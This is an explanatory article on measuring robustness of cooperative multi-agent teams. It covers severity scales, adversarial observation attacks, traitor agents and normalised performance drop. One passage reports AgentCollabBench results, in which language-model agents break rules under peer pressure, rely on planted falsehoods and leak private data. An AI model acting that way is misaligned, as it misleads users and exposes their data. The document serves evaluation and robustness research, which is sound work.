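# Measuring the robustness of cooperative agents: performance drop, robustness curves and rank stability

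## A fixed team, a disturbance and a clean score

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, vehicles or software controllers, that work towards a shared goal. Each agent usually sees only part of the situation, so the team relies on messages and on teammates behaving as expected. Engineers mostly build and compare such teams in simulators where every message arrives and every sensor works. To measure robustness, they disturb the team by a known amount and record how much of its performance remains. This requires a team, a method for choosing its actions, a score, and a disturbance whose strength they can adjust.

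### The team, the score and the disturbance

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested teams in four simulated settings: robotic hands, quadrotor swarms, road traffic and power networks. In the power networks, each agent is the inverter of a solar installation. It observes only its own zone and adjusts its own output, but the voltage at any point depends on the whole network, so the inverters have to coordinate. The largest network has 38 inverters.

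The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step t the world is in some state s. Every agent receives its own partial observation and picks an action on the basis of what it has seen and done so far. The combined action moves the world to a new state and yields a single reward r, which all the agents share. The rules by which the agents choose their actions make up the joint policy π, and its value is the total reward it can expect:

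J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. The team is cooperative because its agents share one reward, so none can gain at another's expense.

Evaluations often use a more readable score than discounted reward, such as the percentage of targets found. Let P be the mean of that score over many episodes, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. A perturbation is a controlled disturbance of the agents' observations, actions, messages or environment, and its severity σ is the number that sets its strength. P(σ) is the mean score at severity σ, and P(0), the clean score, is the mean score with no perturbation. For example, if σ is the probability that each message is lost, P(0.4) is the mean score of a team that loses 40% of its messages on average.

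The value of σ does not fully describe a perturbation. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated four robots that divide ten target locations on a 19 × 19 grid among themselves and visit them all. They dropped the messages the robots use to divide up the work but let every collision warning through. Dropping the warnings as well would probably have made the experiment harsher with the same σ. Their score counts steps travelled, so unlike most scores it rises under a disturbance, and anyone calculating a percentage loss has to reverse the sign.

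### Learned and scripted methods, and why testers freeze them

The methods being compared may be policies, algorithms or communication schemes. A learned policy is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to strengthen behaviour that earns reward. A scripted policy follows rules that a person wrote. All six of Lott and Honary's methods are scripted. In the simplest, the Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm, each robot bids for targets according to its distance from them, the robots pass the bids around, and a robot that receives a better bid for its target gives that target up. When messages are lost, a robot that hasn't been told that a teammate has already reached a target will go there too.

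Some benchmarks use both kinds. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) has a library of learned teammates for training and scripted ones for testing, so that the agent is tested with partners unlike those it trained with. Scripted policies are also used to find out how much of the nominal maximum reward is attainable. For this purpose, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) uses a hand-designed policy that reads the complete state of the game and controls all three players under the same rules as the learned and language-model agents.

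Testers normally freeze a policy before they disturb it, whatever method trained it. Li and colleagues trained their policies without perturbations, fixed them, and only then measured them under 13 kinds of disturbance. Similarly, *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, by default trains each method five times from different random seeds, freezes the final policy from each run, and uses 20 test episodes per condition. If the policy kept learning during the test, P(σ) would reflect both how well the original policy tolerates the disturbance and how fast the algorithm can learn its way around it. Freezing the policy isolates its tolerance. It also ensures that P(0) and P(σ) describe the same policy; otherwise, the difference between them would be hard to interpret.

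Two of the disturbances in *RobustRLlib* do not fit this scheme. One alters the reward, and the other delays the feedback the policy learns from. A frozen policy uses neither the reward nor the feedback, so these disturbances could not change its actions. *RobustRLlib* applies them during training and then tests the resulting policies on the undisturbed task.

For a scripted method, freezing means holding its settings constant. Three of Lott and Honary's methods have a planning depth, which limits how many targets a robot plans ahead. They chose each depth once, from 300 tuning trials that gave equal weight to perfect delivery and to 25% message loss, and kept it for every other condition. The tuning had therefore already adjusted these methods to some extent for message loss before the test began. Similarly, three of the five learned methods in the robot-simulation part of *RobustRLlib*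 train under randomised conditions. Because a frozen method may already have been exposed to a disturbance, readers need to know which disturbances were used in training or tuning. A policy with fixed parameters can also still change its behaviour in response to what it has observed during the episode, as in-context reinforcement learning is meant to do.

### Robustness and resilience

Papers on multi-agent learning often use "robustness" and "resilience" as synonyms. Li and colleagues object to this and distinguish the terms by when the measurement takes place. In their example, a city's power grid faces sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and shifts in local demand on an ordinary day, and a robust grid runs steadily through them. An earthquake or a major short circuit may black out large areas. In that case, robustness is the performance the grid retains under those conditions, and resilience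 is its capacity to stabilise and resume operation afterwards.

In their formal definitions, u is a perturbation drawn from a set U of possible ones, and π is a fixed policy:

J_robust(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], starting from an ordinary state s₀, with u active

J_resilience(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], starting from a perturbed state s_u, with u gone

Both expectations average over the draws of u. In the second, the sum starts at time t_u, when the team is in the perturbed state. To measure it, Li and colleagues run a team under the perturbation, then start a new, undisturbed episode from the state it has reached.

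When U contains a single perturbation at a single severity and the score is discounted reward, J_robust is P(σ), the level of performance under that perturbation, and does not directly measure loss. A team that falls from 100 to 60 is more robust by this definition than one that falls from 50 to 45, although the first has lost 40% of its clean score and the second 10%. One of the study's main findings is that policies which cooperate better in clean conditions also tend to be more robust under mild disturbance, with the link weakening as the disturbance grows. Part of that link follows from the definition, because J_robust is almost equal to J when the severity is close to zero.

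A policy can have one property without the other, as Li and colleagues show with pairs of simulated quadrotors. In one task, each quadrotor flies to its own goal while an adversary adds small errors to what both of them observe. They reach roughly the right place but cannot hold position, because the errors keep pushing them off. Once the errors stop, the same policy takes them from the disturbed state to their goals, so it is resilient but not robust. In the other task, the quadrotors share a goal among obstacles, and the disturbance makes the obstacles larger and more numerous. They still arrive, with minor collisions. The extra obstacles are then removed, and the quadrotors start again from where the disturbance left them, close to the goal. One accelerates too hard and overshoots, and both struggle to settle, so this policy is robust but not resilient. The study's appendix swaps the two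 labels, but its description of the flights supports the ones used here. The second case is a little odd as an example of failed recovery, since the disturbance had left the team nearer its goal than usual. The policy failed because the starting position was unfamiliar, which fits Li and colleagues' view of resilience as a form of generalisation.

Other researchers use "resilience" more broadly. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, define it as the ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of disruptive events. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) likewise counts both absorbing the damage and recovering from it. For each disruption Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues calculate

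J = (tᵢ + F·Δt_f + G·Δt_r) / (tᵢ + Δt_f + Δt_r)

where tᵢ is the time of the incident, Δt_f the time from there to the lowest point, and Δt_r the time allowed for recovery. F is the team's performance during the decline as a fraction of its performance over the same period in an undisturbed run, and G is the same fraction for the recovery. F is thus close to what Li and colleagues call robustness, and G to what they call resilience. Suppose the incident comes at step 100, the decline lasts 50 steps with F = 0.6, and the recovery takes 100 steps with G = 0.8. Then J = (100 + 30 + 80) / 250 = 0.84. If exactly the same thing happens at step 400, J rises to 0.93, because the formula gives full marks for all the time before the incident. A "resilience" score of this kind can look good largely because trouble came late.

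Performance drops, robustness curves and comparisons of rankings are normally taken while the disturbance lasts. They measure robustness in Li and colleagues' narrower sense.

### AgentComm-Bench

AgentComm-Bench, a benchmark published as a preprint in March 2026, combines those three measures in one protocol for testing teams under faulty communication. Four agents perform one of three tasks on a 20 × 20 grid. In the perception task, each agent sees one quadrant of the scene, and the team has to detect 30 objects. The score is F1, which combines the share of reported objects that exist with the share of existing objects that the team reports. In navigation, each agent has 50 steps to reach three waypoints, whose locations it learns only from messages. In search, the team has 50 steps to find 20 targets, and an agent detects a target only by landing on its cell.

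The benchmark includes six impairments. Latency delays messages, packet loss deletes some of them, and bandwidth collapse reduces channel capacity. Asynchronous updates make the agents act at different times, and stale memory gives them outdated information about their partners. Conflicting sensor evidence corrupts the content of the messages. Each impairment has eleven severity levels, and each combination of task, impairment, level and strategy runs for 30 episodes.

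The five communication strategies are the methods under comparison. No-Comm sends nothing. Full-Comm sends every teammate the agent's whole map, a list of 400 numbers, at every step. Compressed-Comm sends the same map at lower numerical precision, which takes an eighth of the data. Event-Triggered sends a message only when the amount to report passes a threshold. ResilientComm, the developers' own proposal, sends every message twice and gives older information less weight. The comparison takes 29,700 episodes in all, and because every agent follows a script, a single processor core runs them in about three and a half minutes. Li and colleagues' experiments with learned policies took about 230,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

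In clean conditions the four communicating strategies tie in every task:

| Task | Score | Clean score without messages | Clean score with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | F1 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Navigation | Waypoints reached | 3.6% | 96.7% |
| Search | Targets found | 20.7% | 26.8% |

What the benchmark can detect depends on how much messages help in each task. In navigation, a team without messages wanders at random and reaches almost nothing, so nearly all of a communicating team's score depends on messages and could be lost with them. In search, messages add 6.1 percentage points. In perception they add nothing, so the task can only measure the harm done by bad messages, not the effect of losing good ones.

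The developers recommend that papers on cooperative agents report five things:

- R1: the clean score.
- R2: the normalised performance drop, meaning the share of the clean score that a method loses, under at least three impairment conditions: packet loss at 20% and 50%, latency at 100 and 300 milliseconds, and one condition specific to the task.
- R3: a robustness curve, which plots the score against severity, for at least one impairment.
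- R4: rank stability, or whether the order of the methods holds under stress, when a paper compares three or more.
- R5: the communication load in bits per step.

The clean score can depend on what R5 covers. ResilientComm uses twice as many bits as Full-Comm. When the developers held it to Full-Comm's budget, it had to cut each message to 200 numbers, the messages could no longer express about half of the possible waypoints, and its clean navigation score fell from 96.7% to 34.2%. The list omits the score without communication, which was 3.6% for navigation and 20.7% for search. Without those two scores, a reader could not tell that navigation depends on messages far more than search does.

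AgentComm-Bench is a good example because it is small and its numbers are easy to follow, but it is weak evidence about real robots. It is a preprint that tests only scripted strategies, in grid worlds, with teams of four. Its developers expect learned strategies to show a different pattern of weaknesses. It also tests fewer distinct strategies than it seems to. In navigation and search, a message only has to mark one grid cell, and that mark survives compression intact and always passes the event threshold. The preprint therefore describes Full-Comm, Compressed-Comm and Event-Triggered as identical in those two tasks, although its area figures put Event-Triggered very slightly ahead.

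Thirty episodes per condition is also a small sample compared with related work. Lott and Honary cite two earlier comparisons of scripted robot teams under poor communication, in which Nayak and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition and Cao and colleagues ran 100. Lott and Honary's own benchmark runs every method on the same 500 target layouts in each of 25 conditions, one ideal and 24 degraded, for a total of 112,500 simulations in the main study.

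## Choosing disturbances and grading their severity

AgentComm-Bench disturbs only communication. Teams can also fail because their sensors give wrong readings, their motors don't carry out the action the policy chose, or the environment has changed since training. A tester must decide which of these problems to simulate, whether to draw the disturbance at random or search for the most harmful one, how many agents to disturb, and how strong to make the disturbance.

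### What the severity number measures

Researchers usually sort perturbations by the part of the agents' decision loop that they alter. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-Gymnasium*, organised a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks this way, with separate "disruptors" for what agents observe, what they do and how the environment behaves. Teams that exchange messages need a fourth family. The severity number has a different physical meaning in each:

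| Family | Typical disturbance | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Noise added to sensor readings | Size of the noise |
| Actions | Another action in place of the chosen one | Probability of a replacement at each step |
| Environment dynamics | Heavier loads, larger obstacles, higher demand | Change in a physical parameter |
| Communication | Late messages | Delay in time steps |
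| Communication | Missing messages | Share of messages lost |

Noise of size 0.1 is severe when a reading runs from 0 to 1 and trivial when it runs from 0 to 100, so the tester also has to give the scale of the readings. For actions, Li and colleagues make an agent follow a disturbing policy π̂ with probability ε and its own policy π the rest of the time:

disturbed policy = ε·π̂ + (1 − ε)·π

If π̂ picks evenly among five actions, about one replacement in five will be the action the agent was going to take anyway, so an ε of 0.1 changes only about 8% of actions.

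Environment parameters are easier to interpret. For example, Li and colleagues vary solar output from 0.7 to 1.3 times its normal level and the top speed of vehicles from 25 to 35 metres per second. However, they also vary some of the rewards, such as the one for rotating an object in the robotic-hand tasks. Changing a reward changes the score even if the team behaves as before, so part of a measured performance drop may come from the scoring.

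The timing of lost messages matters as well as the total. A loss rate of 20% could mean that every message has a one-in-five chance of being lost, or that the channel goes dead for 10 steps in a row out of 50. If agents repeat their messages at every step, random losses do little harm because a message needs only 1.25 attempts on average to get through, but a dead channel leaves the team without news for all 10 steps. Gu and colleagues' benchmark lets testers control the timing by setting how often a disturbance acts, either at fixed intervals or at random moments.

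### Random and worst-case disturbances

A random perturbation imitates ordinary faults. A worst-case perturbation imitates an attacker, or very bad luck, by searching among all disturbances within the severity limit for the one that does the most harm:

P_random(σ) = average score over random disturbances of severity σ

P_worst(σ) = lowest score over all disturbances of severity up to σ

Li and colleagues test both kinds. For observations, their random disturbance is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Their "greedy" attack looks one step ahead and picks the false observation that most changes the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. This may not be the most harmful choice, because switching between two equally good actions doesn't reduce the reward. Their "optimal" attack is a second policy trained by reinforcement learning to reduce the team's total reward, so it can set up a failure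 several steps in advance. The disturbances to actions follow the same pattern, with the greedy version picking the action with the lowest estimated value, or the least likely action if no estimate is available.

The "optimal" disturbance is the worst one the search found, which may not be the worst possible. If a worse one exists, the true worst-case score is lower than the reported one. Apart from sampling error, a weak search can therefore only make a method look more robust than it is.

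Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide an example. Their framework, MARLSafe, tests two learning algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, in battles from the video game StarCraft II. The attack on observations is a quick one called the fast gradient sign method:

s′ = s − ε · sign(∇ₛ Q(s, a*))

Here s is the observation, a* is the agent's preferred action and Q is the network's score for that action. The attack calculates which way to move each number in the observation to lower Q fastest, then moves all of them by ε = 0.05. In a separate test, one agent becomes a "traitor" that has learned to make its own side lose. A third test corrupts the rewards during training. The win rates, each from 32 games, were:

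| Team | Algorithm | No disturbance | Observations attacked | One traitor | Rewards corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | QMIX | 96.9% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 units | MAPPO | 100% | 65.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 units | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 11 units | MAPPO | 100% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

MAPPO looks much more robust than the other algorithm when the observations are false. But the attack calculates a direction once and takes a single step in it. A search that takes many small steps, recalculating the direction each time, will often find a more damaging disturbance, so MAPPO's 65.6% is best read as an upper limit on its worst-case win rate. Guo and colleagues suspect that MAPPO's training explains its advantage, since the agents' networks have the same structure under both algorithms. This particular attack may also be less effective against MAPPO, and only a test with a stronger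 attack could show whether that is the reason.

Testers can easily catch some weak searches. A search has failed if its supposed worst-case attack does less damage than random noise of the same severity. If extra search steps or new starting points keep lowering the score, the search has not yet found the worst case.

Searching over environments is even harder. Li and colleagues draw 50 random settings of the environment and report the worst result. Their quadrotor tasks have nine adjustable parameters. If the team fails only when all nine fall in the harshest third of their ranges, one random draw has a 1 in 19,683 chance of hitting that combination, and 50 draws have a chance of about 0.25%. The worst result can also understate robustness, because it may come from an unlucky run in a fairly mild setting.

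### One agent or the whole team

The scope of a disturbance is the set of agents it affects. Disturbing every agent slightly tests whether minor errors add up, while disturbing one agent heavily tests whether the others can compensate. Li and colleagues use ε = 0.1 for the whole team and ε = 0.2 for a single agent.

The same severity numbers for these two settings can represent equal or very different amounts of disturbance, depending on team size. In the two-agent hand tasks, each setting replaces 0.2 actions per step on average. In the power network with 38 inverters, the single-agent setting still replaces 0.2 actions per step, but the team-wide setting replaces 3.8, which is 19 times as many.

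The study's main text gives ε = 0.2 for every action disturbance to one agent, but its appendix says that the learned attack controls its agent with probability 1. If the appendix is right, the attack produces a fully faulty teammate rather than one that acts wrongly only occasionally. Guo and colleagues' traitor is also fully faulty, and it does more harm than a missing teammate would. They note that ten units trained with these methods can beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time, but ten loyal units and a traitor nearly always lose.

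### Whether robustness carries over

If a policy that copes with one disturbance usually coped with the others, testers could save a lot of work. Li and colleagues' study is large enough to check this. They tested thirteen disturbances: changes to the environment, plus the twelve combinations of three attack strategies (random, greedy and learned), two scopes and two targets (observations and actions). They trained three algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, on 18 tasks, six with robotic hands, six with quadrotors, three in traffic and three in power networks. They also varied 15 training settings one at a time, which produced 34 variants.

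Each trained model went through 27 evaluations: one in clean conditions, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. With five random seeds, this gives 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 experiments. They cover 3,060 trained models (5 × 18 × 34), each tested 27 times.

For every pair of disturbances, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' scores under one and their scores under the other. A high correlation means that models that do well under one disturbance tend to do well under the other. The correlations were significantly lower between families (observations, actions and environment) than within them. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread inside them, gave F(2, 153) = 9.53 for robustness and 14.51 for resilience (both p < 0.001). Scope also mattered, though less clearly, with F(1, 142) = 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience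 (both p < 0.05).

The study's headings call the families and scopes "uncorrelated", which is a stronger claim than its finding that some correlations are lower than others. The p-values also look too small. Thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, but the figures in brackets imply 156 values, as if the analysis had counted every pair twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F values for the families, though the results would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The analysis of scope also uses too many values, 144 for only 66 distinct pairs of observation and action disturbances, and its weaker results might not remain significant if each pair were counted once.

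Other evidence, however, also suggests that it is unwise to call a method "robust" on the basis of one kind of disturbance. Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods designed to be robust. EIR-MAPPO withstood disturbed actions but remained vulnerable to disturbed observations. M3DDPG was designed for small disturbances to every agent and failed when a large one hit a single agent. In their own experiments, MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. They suggest that this is because MADDPG adds random noise to its actions throughout training, so its policies adapt to it.

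### Three ways to build a severity scale

The simplest scale is a physical parameter, such as the share of messages lost or the weight of a load. Engineers can relate it to real equipment, but the task does not always get harder as the parameter increases. Li and colleagues vary electricity demand above and below its normal level, and lower demand makes the voltage easier to control. A scale based only on distance from normal would give the same severity to a helpful change and a harmful one of the same size.

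When the disturbance varies from moment to moment, a level can be a probability distribution. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, delay each message by a random whole number of steps from one to five. The probability of a delay of d steps is the area under a bell curve between d − 0.5 and d + 0.5, rescaled so that the five probabilities add up to 1. The four levels use four different curves, and the mean delays follow from the formula:

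| Level | Centre of the curve | Spread of the curve | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Super hard | 4 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

Although the centres are evenly spaced, the mean delays are not, because no delay can be shorter than one step. This minimum cuts off the left side of the "easy" distribution and raises its mean. As a result, the means for "easy" and "medium" differ by only half a step, while those of the other neighbouring levels differ by nearly a whole one. Plotting the four levels at equal distances therefore distorts the area under the robustness curve. Even at "easy", every message arrives at least one step late. Gao and colleagues treat the case without delay as a separate, fifth setting.

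Some changes have no natural unit. A taxi fleet may face blocked roads, new starting positions and passengers who want to go somewhere else. Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*, considered counting the changes, but pointed out that a single change can transform a task, for instance by turning a reward into a penalty. They instead measured the distance between the original environment and the altered one. For a state s and its counterpart s′, the distance is

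d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r′(s′, a)| + c · T(P, P′) ]

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, T measures the distance between the next-state probabilities, and c is the weight on that distance. The severity K is the sum of the distances over all states. Keren and colleagues created each test by applying random changes until K reached 50, 150 or 200.

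They tested this in three environments with five communication methods. In all 15 combinations, the group kept a smaller share of its original reward as K rose, so the levels were in the right order of severity. But the same K was not equally severe in every environment. At K = 50, groups without communication kept 67% of their reward in the taxi task and 62% in Cleanup, where agents have to clean a river so that apples will grow. At K = 200, they kept 27% in the taxi task and 6% in Cleanup.

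The distance also does not depend on what the agents do. A wall across a street that no taxi uses can add as much to K as a wall across the busiest route. Keren and colleagues' agents kept learning after the change, so the shares they retained reflect relearning as well as tolerance.

### Checking that "high" is worse than "low"

Labels such as "low" and "high" describe what the designer intended. Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, tested whether their labels matched the measured effect. Their benchmark has 900 tasks for teams of language-model agents that pass text to one another. It measures whether agents break a rule under pressure from teammates, adopt a planted falsehood, leak private data from one task into the next, or lose a marked piece of text on its way through the team. For each of these they created a low, a medium and a high level of difficulty and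 collected 150 scores:

| What they increased | What they measured | Low | Medium | High | Correlation with level (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | Turns that broke the rule | 6.8% | 9.7% | 13.9% | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.36) |
| Plausibility of the falsehood | Replies that relied on it | 40.1% | 59.5% | 81.1% | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.55) |
| Intensity of the leakage test | Private items leaked | 7.2% | 11.0% | 26.1% | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
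| Separation between agents | Distance the marked text travelled, as a share of the maximum | 72.7% | 60.5% | 36.0% | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.14) |

All four averages move in the intended direction. The correlations compare the ranking of the levels with the ranking of the scores, and a perfect match would give 1 or −1. They are modest, at 0.15 to 0.41 in size, even though average leakage more than tripled. This is probably because tasks differ so much that the level is a poor predictor of the score on any one of them. In the benchmark's main experiment, the same model leaked nothing in at least three-quarters of the tasks, and so many ties at zero weaken a rank correlation. The scale can therefore be useful even though the correlations are modest. For leakage, however, the interval includes zero, so the order of the levels remains unproven. The check also used only one small model, Llama 3.1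 8B, and a stronger model might react differently.

Mazumder and colleagues also graded every task in the benchmark as easy, medium or hard according to the number of agents, the number of turns and the complexity of the constraints. These grades did much worse than the benchmark's other labels and mostly failed to predict how often agents misbehaved. GPT 4.1 mini leaked 5.0% of private items in easy tasks and 0.5% in hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B relied on the planted falsehood in 48.0% of replies in easy tasks and 40.3% in hard ones. A more complicated task does not necessarily put more pressure on the behaviour that the test measures.

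A tester can check any severity scale in a similar way by running a frozen method at every level from the same set of starting conditions, so that differences between tasks cancel out. Testing several methods is better, because the levels may be in the right order for one method but not for another. The lowest level should have some effect, and the highest should not reduce performance to its minimum. AgentComm-Bench's perception task would fail this check for packet loss because messages add nothing to performance in that task.

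Passing the check only establishes the order of levels within one kind of disturbance. The "high" level of peer pressure raised rule-breaking by 7 percentage points over the "low" level, whereas the "high" level of plausibility raised reliance on the falsehood by 41 points. Li and colleagues use ε = 0.1 for both observations and actions, but it is a noise size in one case and a probability in the other, so comparing a policy's losses at 0.1 does not show which kind of fault it handles better. One remedy is to set each disturbance to the strength at which a reference method loses, say, a fifth of its score, but the disturbances are then equally severe only for that method. Comparing several methods under the same disturbance at the same severity avoids the problem.

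### Disturbing the test or the training

Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. A "post-training" test introduces the disturbance only after training, so it measures how well a policy copes with a disturbance it was not trained on. An "in-training" test applies the disturbance during both training and testing, so it measures how well an algorithm can train a policy to cope with that disturbance.

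Gao and colleagues compared two ways of training eight methods for a task in which eight agents spread out over eight landmarks without seeing one another. When they trained each method on easy delays and tested it at all four delay levels, seven methods got steadily worse from easy to super hard. When they trained each method separately at every level, so that each score came from a different policy, only four did. T2MAC lost 0.51 points of reward between easy and super hard in the first case and 0.30 in the second, which suggests that training at the harsher level helped it adapt. CoDe did better on hard delays after training on easy ones (−3.59) than after training on hard ones (−4.36), probably because its training was unstable, as its results at the hard level varied widely across the four training seeds.

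A disturbance can also be applied only during training. Guo and colleagues, for example, reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each training episode. In StarCraft the highest rewards come from damaging enemies, so the agents learned to run away from fights and never won a game. This experiment measures how fragile the learning process is, not how a well-trained policy would cope with a disturbance.

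## Normalised performance drop

The simplest measure of robustness is the clean score minus the score under disturbance. Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, divide this difference by the clean score and call the result the normalised performance drop, or NPD:

NPD(σ) = [P(0) − P(σ)] / P(0)

In the navigation task, a team that communicates reaches 96.7% of its waypoints in clean conditions. Under the most severe level of stale memory, when agents go 20 steps without fresh information about their partners, it reaches 2.5%. Dividing the loss of 94.2 percentage points by the clean score gives an NPD of 94.2 / 96.7 = 97.4%. An NPD of 0% means that the score did not change, 100% means that it fell to zero, and a negative value means that it rose under the disturbance.

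The formula follows from a simple model of damage. Suppose that a disturbance ruins each success with probability q and never turns a failure into a success. Then

P(σ) = (1 − q) · P(0)

and solving for q gives the NPD. If the model is right, NPD measures how much damage the disturbance does, however good the team was to begin with. NPD misleads when the model is wrong.

### Why divide by the clean score

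Under the same model, the raw drop is q · P(0), so it grows with the clean score. If a fault turns a quarter of each team's successes into failures, a team that starts at 80% loses 20 points and a team that starts at 20% loses 5. The weaker team would look four times as robust only because it had fewer points to lose.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) uses the same formula for this reason. The study tested ten language models, each working as a single agent, on tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, where tasks require several software tools. The disturbances were faults in the information the agent received, such as a missing detail in the request or a false description of a tool. On Toolathlon, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 34.0% to 29.7% and Qwen3.8-Max from 12.0% to 7.1%. The raw drops are similar, at 4.3 and 4.9 points, but GPT-5.6-Sol lost only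 12.6% of its clean score, while Qwen3.8-Max lost 40.8%.

Bansal and Gangwani go further and claim that NPD allows a fair comparison of methods with different clean scores. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the kind of score and on how good the clean scores are.

### Scores with an arbitrary zero

Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves NPD unchanged, because the number cancels. It makes no difference whether a researcher reports waypoints as a percentage or as a count out of twelve. Adding a constant b to every score does make a difference, because b cancels in the numerator but not in the denominator:

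NPD after the shift = [P(0) − P(σ)] / [P(0) + b]

This matters for rewards, which are often negative because the simulator penalises distance, delay or collisions. Gao and colleagues' landmark task, with scores such as −3.59, is an example. Suppose that a team's total reward is −50 in clean conditions and −75 under disturbance:

| Constant added | Clean | Perturbed | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −75 | −50% |
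| 100 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 925 | 2.6% |

With the original rewards, NPD has the wrong sign, so the loss looks like a 50% improvement. The other two rows show the same behaviour and the same 25-point loss, but the loss looks serious in one and trivial in the other. A designer could easily introduce such a shift. If every episode lasts 100 steps, a bonus of 10 per step adds 1,000 to every total without giving the agents any reason to act differently. Using the denominator's absolute value would correct the sign, but the result would still depend on the added constant.

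NPD therefore needs a score whose zero means "none", such as the number of waypoints reached or targets found. On most reward scales, zero is arbitrary because it depends on how someone wrote the reward function.

### Counting successes or failures

Even for a percentage with a true zero, such as a success rate, the relative change depends on whether successes or failures are counted. If a team's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, it loses 11% of its successes, but its failures double. If another team's success rate falls from 50% to 45%, it loses 10% of its successes and its failures rise by 10%. The teams look about equally robust when successes are counted, but the first looks much less robust when failures are counted.

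Xu and colleagues' averages show that this choice can reverse a conclusion. They infer from the relative losses that the faults did more harm on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents:

| Benchmark | Clean | Perturbed | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Increase in failures | Fall in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 | 21.8% | 52% | by a factor of 1.94 |
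| Toolathlon | 25.0% | 18.4% | 6.6 | 26.4% | 9% | by a factor of 1.48 |

The last two columns treat the scores as success rates, and both reverse the order. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so 90% is 9 to 1 and 80% is 4 to 1. If the odds of success fall by a factor of 2.25, the odds of failure rise by the same factor, so it doesn't matter whether a researcher counts successes or failures. However, odds are harder to interpret, and they don't work at exactly 0% or 100%.

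The better choice depends on what the numbers are for. A delivery fleet operator who is paid per parcel will mostly care about the share of successes lost. If each failure is a collision, a doubling of failures matters more than an 11% loss of successes.

### How a weak team can look robust

Dividing by the clean score stops weak methods from looking robust just because they have few points to lose. It doesn't help when the reason a method scores badly also protects it from the disturbance. No-Comm, the AgentComm-Bench team that sends no messages, has an NPD of 0% under all six communication impairments because it has no communication to disrupt. Bansal and Gangwani call it "trivially robust". The best communicating strategy has an average NPD of 41.1% at maximum severity. Sorting the methods by NPD would therefore put No-Comm first, although it reaches only 3.6% of its waypoints.

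Less extreme cases are easier to miss. In Bansal and Gangwani's equal-bandwidth test, ResilientComm had to halve the length of its duplicated messages to match Full-Comm's number of bits. With 40% of messages lost, the navigation results were:

| Strategy | Bits allowed | Clean score | Score at 40% loss | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Comm | Standard | 96.7% | 55.0% | 43.1% |
| ResilientComm | Standard | 34.2% | 31.9% | 6.7% |
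| ResilientComm | Double | 96.7% | 86.1% | 11.0% |

With the standard number of bits, ResilientComm has a much lower NPD than Full-Comm but reaches far fewer waypoints. Halving the length of its messages reduced ResilientComm's score at 40% loss from 86.1% to 31.9%, yet its NPD improved from 11.0% to 6.7%. Many of the shortened messages carry no usable waypoint, so losing them does not lower the team's score.

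At 80% loss, ResilientComm with the standard number of bits does have both a lower NPD (66.7% against 89.7%) and a slightly better score (11.4% against 10.0%).

The same thing happens with current language models. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 had the lowest NPD of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested, at 2.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest, at 46.6%. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from 88.0% to 47.0%, still scored higher under the faults than Kimi-K3, which started from the lowest clean score, 40.0%, and fell to 39.0%.

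These NPDs correctly show that Kimi-K3's score changed less. But an engineer choosing a method for bad conditions needs to know P(σ). If a paper gives the clean score, P(0), and the NPD, readers can calculate P(σ) as P(0) × (1 − NPD).

### Subtracting a floor

The model behind NPD assumes that a strong enough disturbance can ruin every success. But a team that loses all its messages will usually still achieve something by luck or by working alone. If the disturbance destroys only the part of the score above this floor, the model becomes

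P(σ) = floor + (1 − q) · [P(0) − floor]

and solving for q gives the floor-adjusted drop:

floor-adjusted drop = [P(0) − P(σ)] / [P(0) − floor]

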